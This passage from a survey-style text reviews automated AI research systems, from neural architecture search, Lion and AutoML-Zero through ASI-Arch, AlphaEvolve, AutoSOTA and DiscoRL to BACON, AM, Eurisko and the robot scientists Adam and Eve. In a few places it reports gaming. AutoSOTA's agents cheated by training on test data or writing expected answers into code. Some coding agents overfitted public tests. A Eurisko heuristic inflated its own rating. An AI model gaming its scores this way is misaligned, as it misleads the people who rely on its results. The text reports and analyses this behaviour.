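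Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how much the search itself contributed. They took eight methods and five image datasets, and compared each method's networks with networks drawn at random from the same space and trained in the same way:

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

Acc_m is the accuracy of the searched networks and Acc_r that of the random ones, so RI is the percentage improvement from searching. For DARTS on CIFAR-10, RI was 0.32. Several methods had negative values on some datasets, which means their searches did worse than choosing a network at random.

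Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, which scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Even using a deliberately inferior set of operations shifted the distribution by only 0.18 points. Moving from a plain training recipe to one with all the current tricks added more than 3 points, while the largest gain from searching on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. People had put most of the knowledge into the search space and training recipe before the search began.

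This criticism applies best to the cell-based spaces. Zoph and Le's search clearly beat their own random-search control in a space where people had done less of the work beforehand. The criticism doesn't make the networks less useful, but it removes most of the evidence that the search programs were good at discovery.

### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer in a space where good candidates were harder to find by chance. Each candidate was a short program that took the weights, gradient and learning rate and returned an update. It could combine 45 mathematical functions in any order. The best of 2 million random programs was still far worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer, so the researchers started the evolutionary search from AdamW.

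The search used about 3,000 TPU v2 days (one day on one of Google's older AI chips is one TPU day), and the researchers simplified the winning program partly by hand. They removed an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other parts that made no difference. What remained was Lion:

u = sign(0.9 m + 0.1 g)
w_new = w − η(u + λw)
m_new = 0.99 m + 0.01 g

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of a small pull towards zero. The sign function keeps only the direction of each weight's update, so apart from the pull, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

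Lion matched AdamW's accuracy on one image benchmark with a fifth of the pretraining compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On two small text datasets, it trained language models up to twice as fast. But when Chen and colleagues trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on a large, high-quality text collection, they saw no difference in perplexity from the baseline. The Lion models did slightly better on a set of language tasks, though the researchers say perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure.

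The sign function wasn't new either, since human-designed optimizers had used it in 1993 and 2018, though with different rules for the running average. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, and treats this as independent support for them. It is some support, but two searches can agree just because they use similar components.

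### AutoML-Zero

The searches described so far could not have made a paradigm jump, because gradient descent was built into all of them. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to remove as much human design as possible. Each candidate was a program with three functions: Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn changes the memory once the correct answer is available. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations typically taught by the end of high school, such as adding numbers or multiplying vectors. The list excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. Candidates did not have to be neural networks, so a depth 4 discovery was possible in principle.

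In the best-known result, an evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation, which computes the gradient for each weight layer by layer. The researchers made the task much easier by generating the data with two-layer "teacher" networks, allowing only operations that such networks use, and fixing the length of each function to match the known solution. One of those operations, the Heaviside step function, is the derivative of ReLU, so the search could use that derivative without having a general way to compute derivatives.

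In a less constrained experiment, programs started empty, could use nearly the whole list of operations, and had to distinguish between pairs of object classes from CIFAR-10. The search ran for about five days on 10,000 processes. On the full-sized images, the best program scored 84.06%, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer neural network and 77.65% for a linear method. The program combined techniques that human researchers already knew: it added noise to its input, multiplied two versions of that input through a matrix of weights, computed the gradient correctly, rescaled it to a fixed length, and summed the weights over the course of training.

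Real and colleagues also got at least one result they could not explain. When they started from a working network and gave it the task of distinguishing ten classes, 24 of 30 runs evolved a learning rate that depended on the average of the weights, while none of the 30 control runs did. The idea is unfamiliar, but it is a change of settings, which is depth 1.

AutoML-Zero shows that people's habits aren't the only reason for using gradient descent. Its search could have settled on other methods but arrived at gradient descent, at least on small problems with labelled answers. That could be because gradient methods are the best available, or because they are the easiest good methods to reach through small changes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides little evidence about whether better methods exist, because its search space excluded many known ones.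 Programs had no loops, so a deep network would have needed a separate discovery for every layer. They also could not represent convolution or batch normalization, which were both in use by 2015 and standard by the time of the experiment.

### Why the gains stayed local

On the four-step scale of depth, the products come out as follows.

| Product | What people had fixed | What the search changed | Depth |
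|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's networks | Type of layer, training method | Filter sizes, connections, a recurrent cell | 1 to 2 |
| NASNet, AmoebaNet, DARTS | Stacking of cells, menu of operations | The cell | 2 |
| Evolved Transformer | Attention and convolution as ingredients | How they combine | 2, arguably 3 |
| Primer | The transformer as starting point | An activation function, a small convolution | 2 |
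| Lion | Gradients as input, AdamW as starting point | The update rule | 2 |
| AutoML-Zero | Operations, the three functions | The whole algorithm | Nothing new beyond 2 |

The cell searches arguably fall short of depth 3, because a convolutional network with unusual wiring is much closer to its predecessors than a transformer is to a recurrent network. Some people would place them there anyway, since the field calls the resulting networks architectures.

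The usual explanation is that people chose the building blocks, which limited what the search could find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the search that produced Lion. Familiar optimizers had inspired their search space, which biased the search towards similar ones. The space also lacked the functions needed for more advanced methods that use the curvature of the loss. People later designed Muon, which is related to one of those methods.

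However, widening the search space makes good programs rare. Real and colleagues estimated that only 1 in 10 million candidates was acceptable for linear regression, about the simplest learning task, even after they had restricted the operations to useful ones. Evolution beat random search by a factor of five on this task, and by more on harder ones. Searching adds little in a narrow space, where almost everything works, but a wide space has so few working programs that the search uses up its budget rediscovering what people already know. Chen and colleagues let programs use loops, conditions and functions of their own, but removed these features because they didn't improve the results.

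Scoring candidates on small tests also affected what these searches found. Each test of a candidate optimizer for Lion took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In about half of 50 runs, programs soon began improving at the small task while getting worse at a larger one. When Real and colleagues allowed only ten passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that decays over time, compared with 3 of 30 when they allowed a hundred passes. The 2025 optimizer search trained for only 500 steps, which may be why its winner responded more to recent gradients than Adam does. A method whose benefits appear only late in training would have had little chance of being selected in any of these experiments.

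Finally, each candidate had to compete immediately. As in natural selection, a change that lowered the score in the evolutionary searches usually died out, though a change with no effect could survive. By the end of the Lion runs, about 70% of the statements in a typical program did nothing. The researchers had kept such statements because they can become parts of later improvements. This kind of search can accumulate neutral changes but can't pass through large drops in score, so a new way of acquiring competence would be hard to reach if it needed several parts before it worked at all.

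### What is still in use

Little of what these searches found reached the largest AI systems. Zoph and Le's recurrent cell was added to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but transformers soon replaced recurrent networks for most language work. NASNet and AmoebaNet are now mainly of historical interest. Small components have lasted better. For example, NVIDIA used squared ReLU, the simplest of Primer's changes, in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024.

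Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google was using Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on search ads. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) lists the same use, but that doesn't prove the model still depends on Lion. The survey also says that the sign function can prevent some models from converging, and describes a modified Lion that uses a smoother function instead. Although Lion is available to anyone, AdamW was still the usual choice for language models when Muon began to compete with AdamW.

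### What carries over to agents that write code

A research agent built on a language model can write loops, symbolic learners or anything else that a computer can run, so the argument from bounded search spaces does not apply to it directly. Yang (2026) claims in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, that AI can search a larger space of learning-algorithm configurations than human researchers can explore by hand. That is plausible, but size was not the main difficulty. Zoph and Le's space was already far too large for any person to explore, and it contained only convolutional networks.

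Language models probably help most in large search spaces where good programs are rare. Random changes to code nearly always break it or do nothing, while a model trained on the literature can propose a complete, working algorithm in one step. It can therefore find algorithms that evolutionary search could not reach. The risk is that it finds only the kinds of algorithms that the literature already describes.

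The limits that came from scoring could persist unchanged. AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch, two later systems in which language models propose the candidates, still depend on automatic scores. An agent that keeps whatever wins a short test on a small model faces the same pressure towards quick, local gains, however freely it writes code. Architecture search is a good guide to agents used this way, so we should expect them to produce many changes at depths 1 and 2, and many of the gains to disappear at scale.

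Results from neural architecture search are a much weaker guide to agents that also decide what to test and how. When a promising idea fails, a human researcher may suspect the learning rate, fix it and try again, or argue that the idea deserves a larger experiment. The evolutionary searches could do neither. They were also small by present standards: 3,000 of the chips used in the Lion search could repeat all of it in a day. These searches give good reason to doubt that trying more designs is enough to produce a new paradigm, but they are hardly a test of whether a more intelligent researcher could find one.

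## What language-model research agents have found so far

Research agents built on language models come closer to that test. They can read papers and earlier results, propose an idea and explain why it should work, write the code, run the experiment, and revise the idea. An architecture search program receives only a score for each candidate.

Some of these systems are still close to evolutionary search, except that a language model makes the changes that used to be random. Others take a project from a question to a finished paper. Results from both kinds so far range from faster code for existing models to new network layers.

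### One cycle of ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch works on the same problem as the architecture searches. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave it the task of improving linear attention. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it token by token, which avoids computation that grows with the square of the text's length. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture that corrects what is already in its memory instead of only adding to it.

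Each cycle starts from a pool of the 50 best designs so far. The program draws one parent from the top ten and four other designs for reference. A language model called the Researcher reads summaries of these designs, along with three notes from a collection that condenses about 100 papers on linear attention. These are the notes that best match the weaknesses found in earlier experiments. The Researcher then writes a motivation for a new design and its code in one pass, because a separate programmer might not implement the idea faithfully.

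The design then goes through two checks. One model compares its motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. Automated analysis and a second review check for coding errors, such as giving the network access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. A small version of the design, with 20 million parameters, then trains on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log, repairs the code and resubmits it.

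The trained network gets a score:

Fitness = (1/3) · [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J]

The two Δ terms are the design's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and on benchmarks. The function σ flattens for large improvements so that no single measure dominates. J is a language model's rating between 0 and 1, based on novelty, elegance and complexity. Finally, another model compares the result with those of the design's parent and siblings and records which changes seem to have helped, for use in later cycles.

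This scoring system could hardly have singled out a very large advance. Improvement beyond a certain size adds almost nothing to a design's fitness. Xu and colleagues also discard any design whose training loss falls more than 10% below the baseline, since a drop that large probably means information is leaking from the answers. This is a sensible precaution against false discoveries, but it would also exclude a real breakthrough of that size.

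### The margin over human designs

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 of these small experiments, using about half of the project's roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. Of the designs tested, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 of those beat the existing designs. They then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best finalist averaged 52.01 points across 14 accuracy benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The finalist's gain over DeltaNet was 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34.

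The best finalist's lead over DeltaNet narrowed as the networks grew. On the seven tasks reported at every size, it was 3.1 points at 20 million parameters, 2.9 at 340 million and 1.4 at 1.3 billion. The amount of training text and the number of test questions also varied, so this isn't a clean scaling trend, but a shrinking lead is what one would expect if the search had partly selected for success at small scale. Most of the remaining lead came from benchmarks the search had already used, where it was 1.5 points, compared with 0.25 on six new benchmarks.

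The new designs compare even less favourably once compute is counted. All five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Because every network was trained on the same amount of text, the new designs used more computing time. DeltaNet would probably close some of the gap, and might close all of it, if it were trained for as long.

The finalists add extra paths through the layer, some for nearby tokens and some for distant ones, with learned gates that decide how much each path contributes. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. Among the top 105 designs, it traced 48.6% of the ideas to the literature and 44.8% to earlier experiments in the run, and classified only 6.6% as original. The original share was higher, at 10.4%, among the other designs. A language model's classification is only rough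 evidence of originality, but the designs themselves also suggest little originality, since gates and convolutions are familiar parts.

They mostly belong at depth 2, since they rearrange components inside one kind of layer. But some of what the agent learned carried over to other layers. When the system applied its rules about gating and routing to three other families of linear-attention and recurrent networks, their scores rose by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

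*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports an architecture result with the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and 0.97-point gain. The matching figures suggest that it is the same run, so it should not count as a replication. The paper's new result is that strategies the agent evolved for cleaning pretraining text improved average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, and scores on some knowledge tests by more than 18 points. Choosing better data is a depth 1 change, and here it brought about four times as many points as redesigning the network, though the comparison is risky because the two gains come from different experiments.

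### Faster code for the same model

The agents' most practical successes do not change the model's design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a database of programs and uses the better ones as examples in its prompts. A fast language model proposes many changes, and a stronger one proposes fewer, better ones. The system runs each new program, scores it automatically and stores the result. People must provide the scoring code, so AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a computer can check the answer.

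One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another divides large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces in a more efficient way. This made one kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chip, 23% faster, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If f is the share of training time that the kernel used, then

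f · (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

which gives f of about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of that kernel could have saved only this 5%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so the improvement fed back into the agent's own production, but each turn of that loop brings little unless the agent keeps finding new things to speed up.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, by up to 32.5%, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google chip. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. It did this by making 15 successive edits to a gradient-based search program, changing the optimizer, the initial values and the loss function. The matrix algorithm is new mathematics, but the improved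 search program still used gradient descent.

Other companies have had similar success with kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and says work that took engineers weeks now takes hours. Anthropic has tested its models by asking them to speed up code that trains a small language model. The models made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These are the company's own figures, and a large multiple partly reflects how slow the original code was. A 52-fold saving is unlikely in a frontier training run, where engineers have already removed much of the waste. The improvement between the two dates is more informative because it shows how quickly models have become better at this kind of work.

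None of these changes has an obvious place on the four-step scale of depth. A faster kernel performs essentially the same calculation as a slower one, so the trained model is the same. The changes are best described as below depth 1.

### From training scripts to whole papers

Autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a language model more room to change how a network learns. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes how the program works. The agent edits a single file of code for training a small language model. The edited code trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The program then measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and keeps the edit if the result is better than the previous best. Otherwise it restores the old file, and the agent tries something else.

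The loop is much better suited to finding learning rates, batch sizes and small changes to the network (depths 1 and 2) than new learning methods. The agent could replace the whole training script with a method nobody has thought of, but that method would have five minutes to beat a transformer that people have already tuned.

*AutoSOTA* tested a more elaborate team of agents on recent papers from AI conferences. Its developers started with 2,347 papers that came with usable code, tried 745 of them, and kept 125 whose main experiment the system could install and repeat within four GPU-hours. The agents read each paper, got the code running, reproduced the result and tried to beat it. They beat it for 105 papers, taking about five hours on each. The developers report an average gain of nearly 10%, but the gains they list for the individual papers average about 7.5%. A few large improvements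 raise that average, and the median gain is about 2.7%.

The developers classify 64 of the 125 outcomes as algorithmic innovation, but these outcomes vary widely. In one, the agents worked on a method that speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft its next tokens. They increased the speed by 13%, mostly by removing a line of code that corrupted the drafts. In another, they halved the remaining error of a program that plans delivery routes. They used mostly standard methods, such as testing 128 transformed versions of each problem instead of 8 and tidying up the routes afterwards, and the running time rose from 3.7 to 103 seconds. The agents came closer to a new algorithm in a study of moral associations between words, where they replaced one step of spreading information through a network of words with six steps of different strengths. Combined with some tuning and with smoothed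 strengths for the links between words, this improved the result by 8.6%.

These improvements are useful, and a human researcher would be pleased with several of them. They are at depths 1 and 2, though some are repairs, which, like faster kernels, don't fit the scale well.

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators, comes up with its own research ideas, runs the experiments, plots the results, writes a paper and reviews it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists two accounts of the system, a 2024 preprint and a 2026 article in Nature. The system can start from code that people provide or work without a template. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

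That paper reported that a penalty the agent added to a network's loss function didn't help the network cope better with new combinations of familiar elements. If the penalty had worked, it would have been a depth 2 change. The AI Scientist's main achievement is that one system can carry out all the steps of a small research project. It hasn't yet shown that it can find an important question that people missed.

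### DiscoRL and the search for a learning rule

The strongest candidate for a deeper discovery comes from a system with no language model. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in Nature in 2025, searched for a new reinforcement learning rule. Such rules, which people normally write by hand, determine how an agent changes after it acts and sees the reward. A typical rule has the agent predict its future reward and makes actions more likely if they turn out better than predicted.

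In DiscoRL, a second neural network takes the place of the handwritten rule. It looks at what the agent did, what reward followed and what the agent had predicted, and produces targets for the agent's outputs. Some of those outputs are predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning, so the rule network can use them for whatever proves helpful. Both networks learn by following gradients:

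w_new = w − η · ∂D/∂w
φ_new = φ + β · ∂J/∂φ

Here w and φ are the weights of the agent and the rule network. D measures the distance between the agent's outputs and the targets, and J is the reward that agents earn after learning from the rule network's targets. The step sizes are η and β. Many agents learn at once in different games, and the rule network gradually learns to give targets that make them play well.

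The rule that DiscoRL discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed human-designed rules on those games, including the one used in MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program. It also worked well on games that were not used to discover it. The search in DiscoRL decided much of what an agent should try to predict, which goes further than Lion, where the search improved one formula for applying gradients.

This is arguably a paradigm jump. The new rule consists of a neural network's weights, and nobody chose what some of the quantities it uses mean. Researchers can't inspect it as they would a short equation, and mathematical results about handwritten rules may not apply to it.

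The case against counting DiscoRL as depth 4 is stronger. Each agent is an ordinary neural network that learns from reward by trial and error, using gradient descent. The rule changes only the targets of that process, and gradient descent also found the rule. The existing tools for examining neural networks still work on the agents and the rule network. DiscoRL therefore changed the objective within gradient-trained networks, which is depth 3. It would be a stronger candidate for depth 4 if a discovered rule could change the agent without gradients, but the method doesn't allow that.

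### The discoveries by depth

| Result | What the system changed | Reported gain | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, scheduling | Placement of jobs in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Below 1 |
| AlphaEvolve, kernel | Division of matrix multiplications | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini training time down 1% | Below 1 |
| KernelEvolve | Low-level code for AI chips | 1.5 to 2 times faster | Below 1 |
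| Anthropic's training-code task | Speed of a small training program | About 52 times faster | Below 1 |
| ASI-Evolve, data | Cleaning of pretraining text | 3.96 points | 1 |
| Autoresearch | One training script, in five-minute trials | Varies by run | 1 to 2 |
| AutoSOTA | Settings, losses, components, bug fixes | About 7.5% on average, median 2.7% | 1 to 2 |
| The AI Scientist, workshop paper | A penalty in the loss function | None | 2 |
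| ASI-Arch | Paths and gates in a linear-attention layer | 0.97 points | 2, arguably 3 |
| DiscoRL | The targets from which agents learn | Better than human-designed rules on Atari | 3 |

Nothing in the table reaches depth 4. Language-model agents have been most successful at making models cheaper to run or train without changing the models themselves. Their gains from new architectures are smaller and less certain. The only clear depth 3 result came from a system that researchers built specifically for the purpose.

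The table mixes percentages, points and speeds, and it includes only results that somebody chose to publish, so a success rate calculated from it would be misleading. But none of the results in it involved a deeper change, even though the systems were quite different.

### Whether the tasks rewarded small steps

One explanation is that the assignments favored incremental work. Nearly all of these agents had to raise a given score on a given task, often within hours, and the easiest way to do that is to improve existing methods. If this explanation is right, the results reflect the assignments as much as the agents' abilities.

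The agents had narrow assignments. *Sequence-Aware Split Heuristic to Mitigate SM Underutilization in FlashAttention-3 Low-Head-Count Decoding* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an attention kernel on a live GPU. The agent could change only how the work was divided, because the researchers had frozen everything that might affect the kernel's output. ASI-Arch's instructions require every new layer to use the same input and output formats as DeltaNet, and even to keep its name. *AutoSOTA* forbids changes to the data, the split between training and test examples, and how scores are calculated.

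Such rules are useful because a fixed test makes cheating easier to detect. In early experiments, AutoSOTA's agents often raised their scores by cheating, so the developers added a supervising agent to stop behaviour such as training on test data or writing the expected answers into the program. But a fixed test also prevents an agent from arguing that the test measures the wrong thing. An agent proposing a new paradigm may need to make that argument, because the new paradigm can look worse than the old one by the old one's standards.

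Still, the assignments don't fully explain the results. ASI-Arch's instructions were to make "significant architectural modifications, not just tweaks", and the agent was free to try strange ideas within the limits of one layer. It tried some, including mechanisms borrowed from physics, but the designs that survived relied on gates and convolutions. This may mean that strange ideas rarely work, or that they need more development than a single short training run allows.

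*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that agents prefer tuning. The study examined 121 runs of four systems resembling AlphaEvolve, on mathematical and programming problems, and sorted the agents' edits into nine types. Tuning numerical settings was the most common type, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The agents were therefore not simply responding to what the task rewarded.

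Pelleriti and colleagues studied problems outside AI research, and newer models may behave differently. Their results also show that a rising score can be misleading. They rescored solutions to programming contests on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, an agent's public score improved while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points.

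A fairer test of whether agents can make deep discoveries would let them choose the question, give them months of computing time, and judge early results by their promise instead of their score. The AI Scientist could choose its own question, at least in its mode without templates, but largely lacked the other two conditions. Until someone runs such a test, the published results are good evidence of how agents handle short, well-defined assignments, but only weak evidence of what they could do with a research programme of their own.

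### Work that laboratories have not published

The newest papers don't change this picture much. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), for example, is again about GPU kernels. But the companies with the best models and the most computing power choose what to reveal. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe self-improvement at these companies only through what the companies publish, and that this hides the most advanced work in particular.

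The table may also be more likely to omit deep discoveries than modest ones. A company can announce that a kernel runs 23% faster without revealing much, but it would have reason to keep a new architecture that beat the transformer secret for as long as possible. Even modest results can take a long time to appear. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's scheduling program in May 2025, after running it in its data centres for more than a year.

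## Conceptual novelty in machine discovery, from BACON to the robot scientists and after

Computer programs were making scientific discoveries, or at least reproducing known ones, decades before language models could write research papers. Some found laws in tables of measurements, while others invented mathematical definitions or ran experiments on yeast. The results from research agents leave open whether a machine can come up with a new concept or only with new answers in terms that people have given it, and the record of these earlier programs helps with that question.

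### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity means finding unnoticed ideas within a conceptual space, a set of rules that determines which ideas make sense. Transformational creativity means changing those rules. Euclid's geometry, for example, allows exactly one parallel to a line through a point outside it. When mathematicians gave up that rule, they got geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

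Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, express this idea as a graph. Each node is a rule or an assumption, and arrows lead from each rule to whatever it depends on. Axioms are the nodes that depend on nothing else. The transformative potential of a node v is the number of nodes that rest on it, directly or indirectly:

T(v) = |depends(v)|

Newton's formula for momentum, p = mv, depends on the assumption that time is the same for everyone. Relativity drops that assumption, and the formula becomes p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²). Schapiro and colleagues prove that the node with the greatest potential is always an axiom. A rule that isn't an axiom depends on some other node u. Everything that depends on the rule also depends on u, as does the rule itself, so u has at least one more dependent than the rule does.

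The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. The score reflects only how much a change would disrupt, so someone who denied an axiom of physics at random would score as well as Einstein. But the graph is useful for judging a discovery, because it draws attention to how much depended on what the machine changed. In AI, the scaling trends and the study of optimizers depend on the assumption that networks learn by gradient descent, while very little depends on the choice of one activation function.

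### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed BACON from the late 1970s onwards to find numerical laws in data. It relied on three simple rules:

- If a quantity stays constant, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, calculate their product.

These rules are enough to recover Kepler's third law of 1619, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P). The table shows them applied to modern values, with D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

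| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two to get D³/P², which stays within about 0.2% of 1. If the program tolerates small errors, it reports a law.

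People can do this too. In 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 students the two columns without saying what they were, and four of them found Kepler's law. Most of the difficulty was gone once the columns existed. Kepler started from Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky from a moving Earth. To get distances from the Sun, he needed Copernicus's arrangement of the planets, and he had already worked out that their orbits are ellipses. He also had to believe that distance and period were related at all, and he looked for the relation for more than twenty years.

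A later version, BACON.4, could introduce quantities that were missing from its data. Given the currents through different wires connected to different batteries, it assigned each wire a number that made the currents fit a law. The number behaved like electrical conductance. This was a small conceptual step, but the programmers had planned for steps of this kind by giving the program a procedure for attaching numbers to objects.

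### AM and Eurisko

AM, which Douglas Lenat described in his 1976 Stanford dissertation, had no data to explain. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and roughly 250 heuristics, which were rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging how interesting they were. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program, and many of its heuristics worked by editing these programs.

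AM reached the idea of number by removing part of its test for whether two lists are equal. The test compares the first members of the lists, then applies itself to the rest of each list. Without the comparison of members, it succeeds whenever two lists have the same length, and what such lists have in common is a number. AM went on to arithmetic and divisors. A heuristic for examining extreme cases led it to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. AM also arrived at unique factorization and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it could not prove anything.

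After that, AM produced less and less of interest. Lenat concluded that its heuristics suited sets better than numbers and that it needed new ones. His next program, Eurisko, was an early attempt at recursive self-improvement. It stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that heuristics could change heuristics. It also showed how such a system can go wrong, when one heuristic earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable concepts.

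Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under a fixed budget. Lenat entered its designs in the American championship in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. The 1981 fleet consisted mainly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, which human players had not thought worth building. Lenat reviewed the program's results after each overnight run and discarded the poor ones. He credited the wins about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

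*Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, a 1984 paper by Lenat and John Seely Brown, attributes AM's success to Lisp. Lisp had grown out of mathematical logic, so a short Lisp program that defines a mathematical idea often still defines one after a small random change. AM was therefore searching a space that happened to be full of good concepts. As its definitions grew longer, fewer changes produced anything meaningful. Heuristics written as pages of code had the same problem, so Lenat had to break them into many small labelled parts before Eurisko could usefully edit them. By contrast, AutoML-Zero, which later evolved learning algorithms from basic arithmetic, searched a space where almost nothing worked.

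Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna were more critical in a paper in the same issue of the journal. They compared Lenat's general description of AM with the details in his dissertation and found that they did not match well. The description suggested a simple, uniform method, but some heuristics looked so specialized that a reader could suspect Lenat had written them with a known discovery in mind. The published account did not contain enough detail to rebuild the program, so nobody could use it to settle the question.

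Lenat and Brown's explanation is more damaging to the idea of a general discovery machine, even though Lenat created AM. They accept that AM made discoveries but attribute much of its success to the language in which a person had written the concepts.

### Adam and Eve

Ross King and his colleagues built two laboratory robots, Adam and Eve, that produced biological results new to science. Adam looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes. Biochemists know what reactions these enzymes catalyze but not which genes encode them. Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes from other organisms, and it proposed a yeast gene as a candidate if the gene resembled one that encoded the enzyme in another organism. It then grew a strain of yeast lacking the gene, added selected nutrients, and compared the strain's growth with that of normal yeast.

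King and colleagues reported in *The Automation of Science* (2009) that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and that 12 hypotheses without previous evidence passed a standard test of statistical significance. Three of the genes it tested turned out to code for the same enzyme, which helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. The researchers supported this finding with manual experiments.

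Eve searches for drugs by testing part of a chemical library, fitting a statistical model that relates a compound's structure to its effect, and using the model to choose what to test next. In 2015, Eve's developers reported that a compound already studied as a cancer drug blocks DHFR, an enzyme that one malaria parasite needs. In 2018, they reported that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient of some toothpastes, also blocks the enzyme, even in parasites that resist an existing drug.

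These findings are new and useful, but biologists already had the ideas of a gene coding for an enzyme and a compound blocking an enzyme. Adam and Eve filled in unknown entries in a scheme they could not revise.

### Who supplied the representation

Each of these programs has met the same objection, that people had chosen the terms used to state the problem and that choosing them was the creative part. Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) makes a general version of this objection, describing early discovery systems as auxiliary because human scientists had written all their logic and rules.

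| System | What people supplied | What the system contributed |
|---|---|---|
| BACON | Two columns of figures, three rules | The combination D³/P² |
| BACON.4 | Measured currents, a procedure for attaching numbers to objects | A number for each wire |
| AM | Set theory in Lisp, about 250 heuristics | Definitions of numbers and primes |
| Eurisko | The rules of the game, a language for heuristics, selection of results | Unusual fleets, revised heuristics |
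| Adam | A model of metabolism, the form of every hypothesis | Links between particular genes and enzymes |
| Eve | The compounds, the target, the test | A choice of what to test, and several active compounds |

The objection is decisive against BACON's Kepler result and both robots. It is weaker against AM, because no one had put numbers or primes into the program, and all arithmetic rests on the concept of number. In Boden's terms, AM may have transformed its own conceptual space without transforming anyone else's.

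The objection, if taken too far, would also count against people. Kepler had Brahe's records and Copernicus's system. Einstein had help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann with the geometry he needed for general relativity. Every discoverer begins with somebody else's representation, so a fairer test is whether the discoverer improved it. AM and BACON.4 did, but only slightly, and only where their designers had made it easy.

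### New proofs and new concepts in 2026

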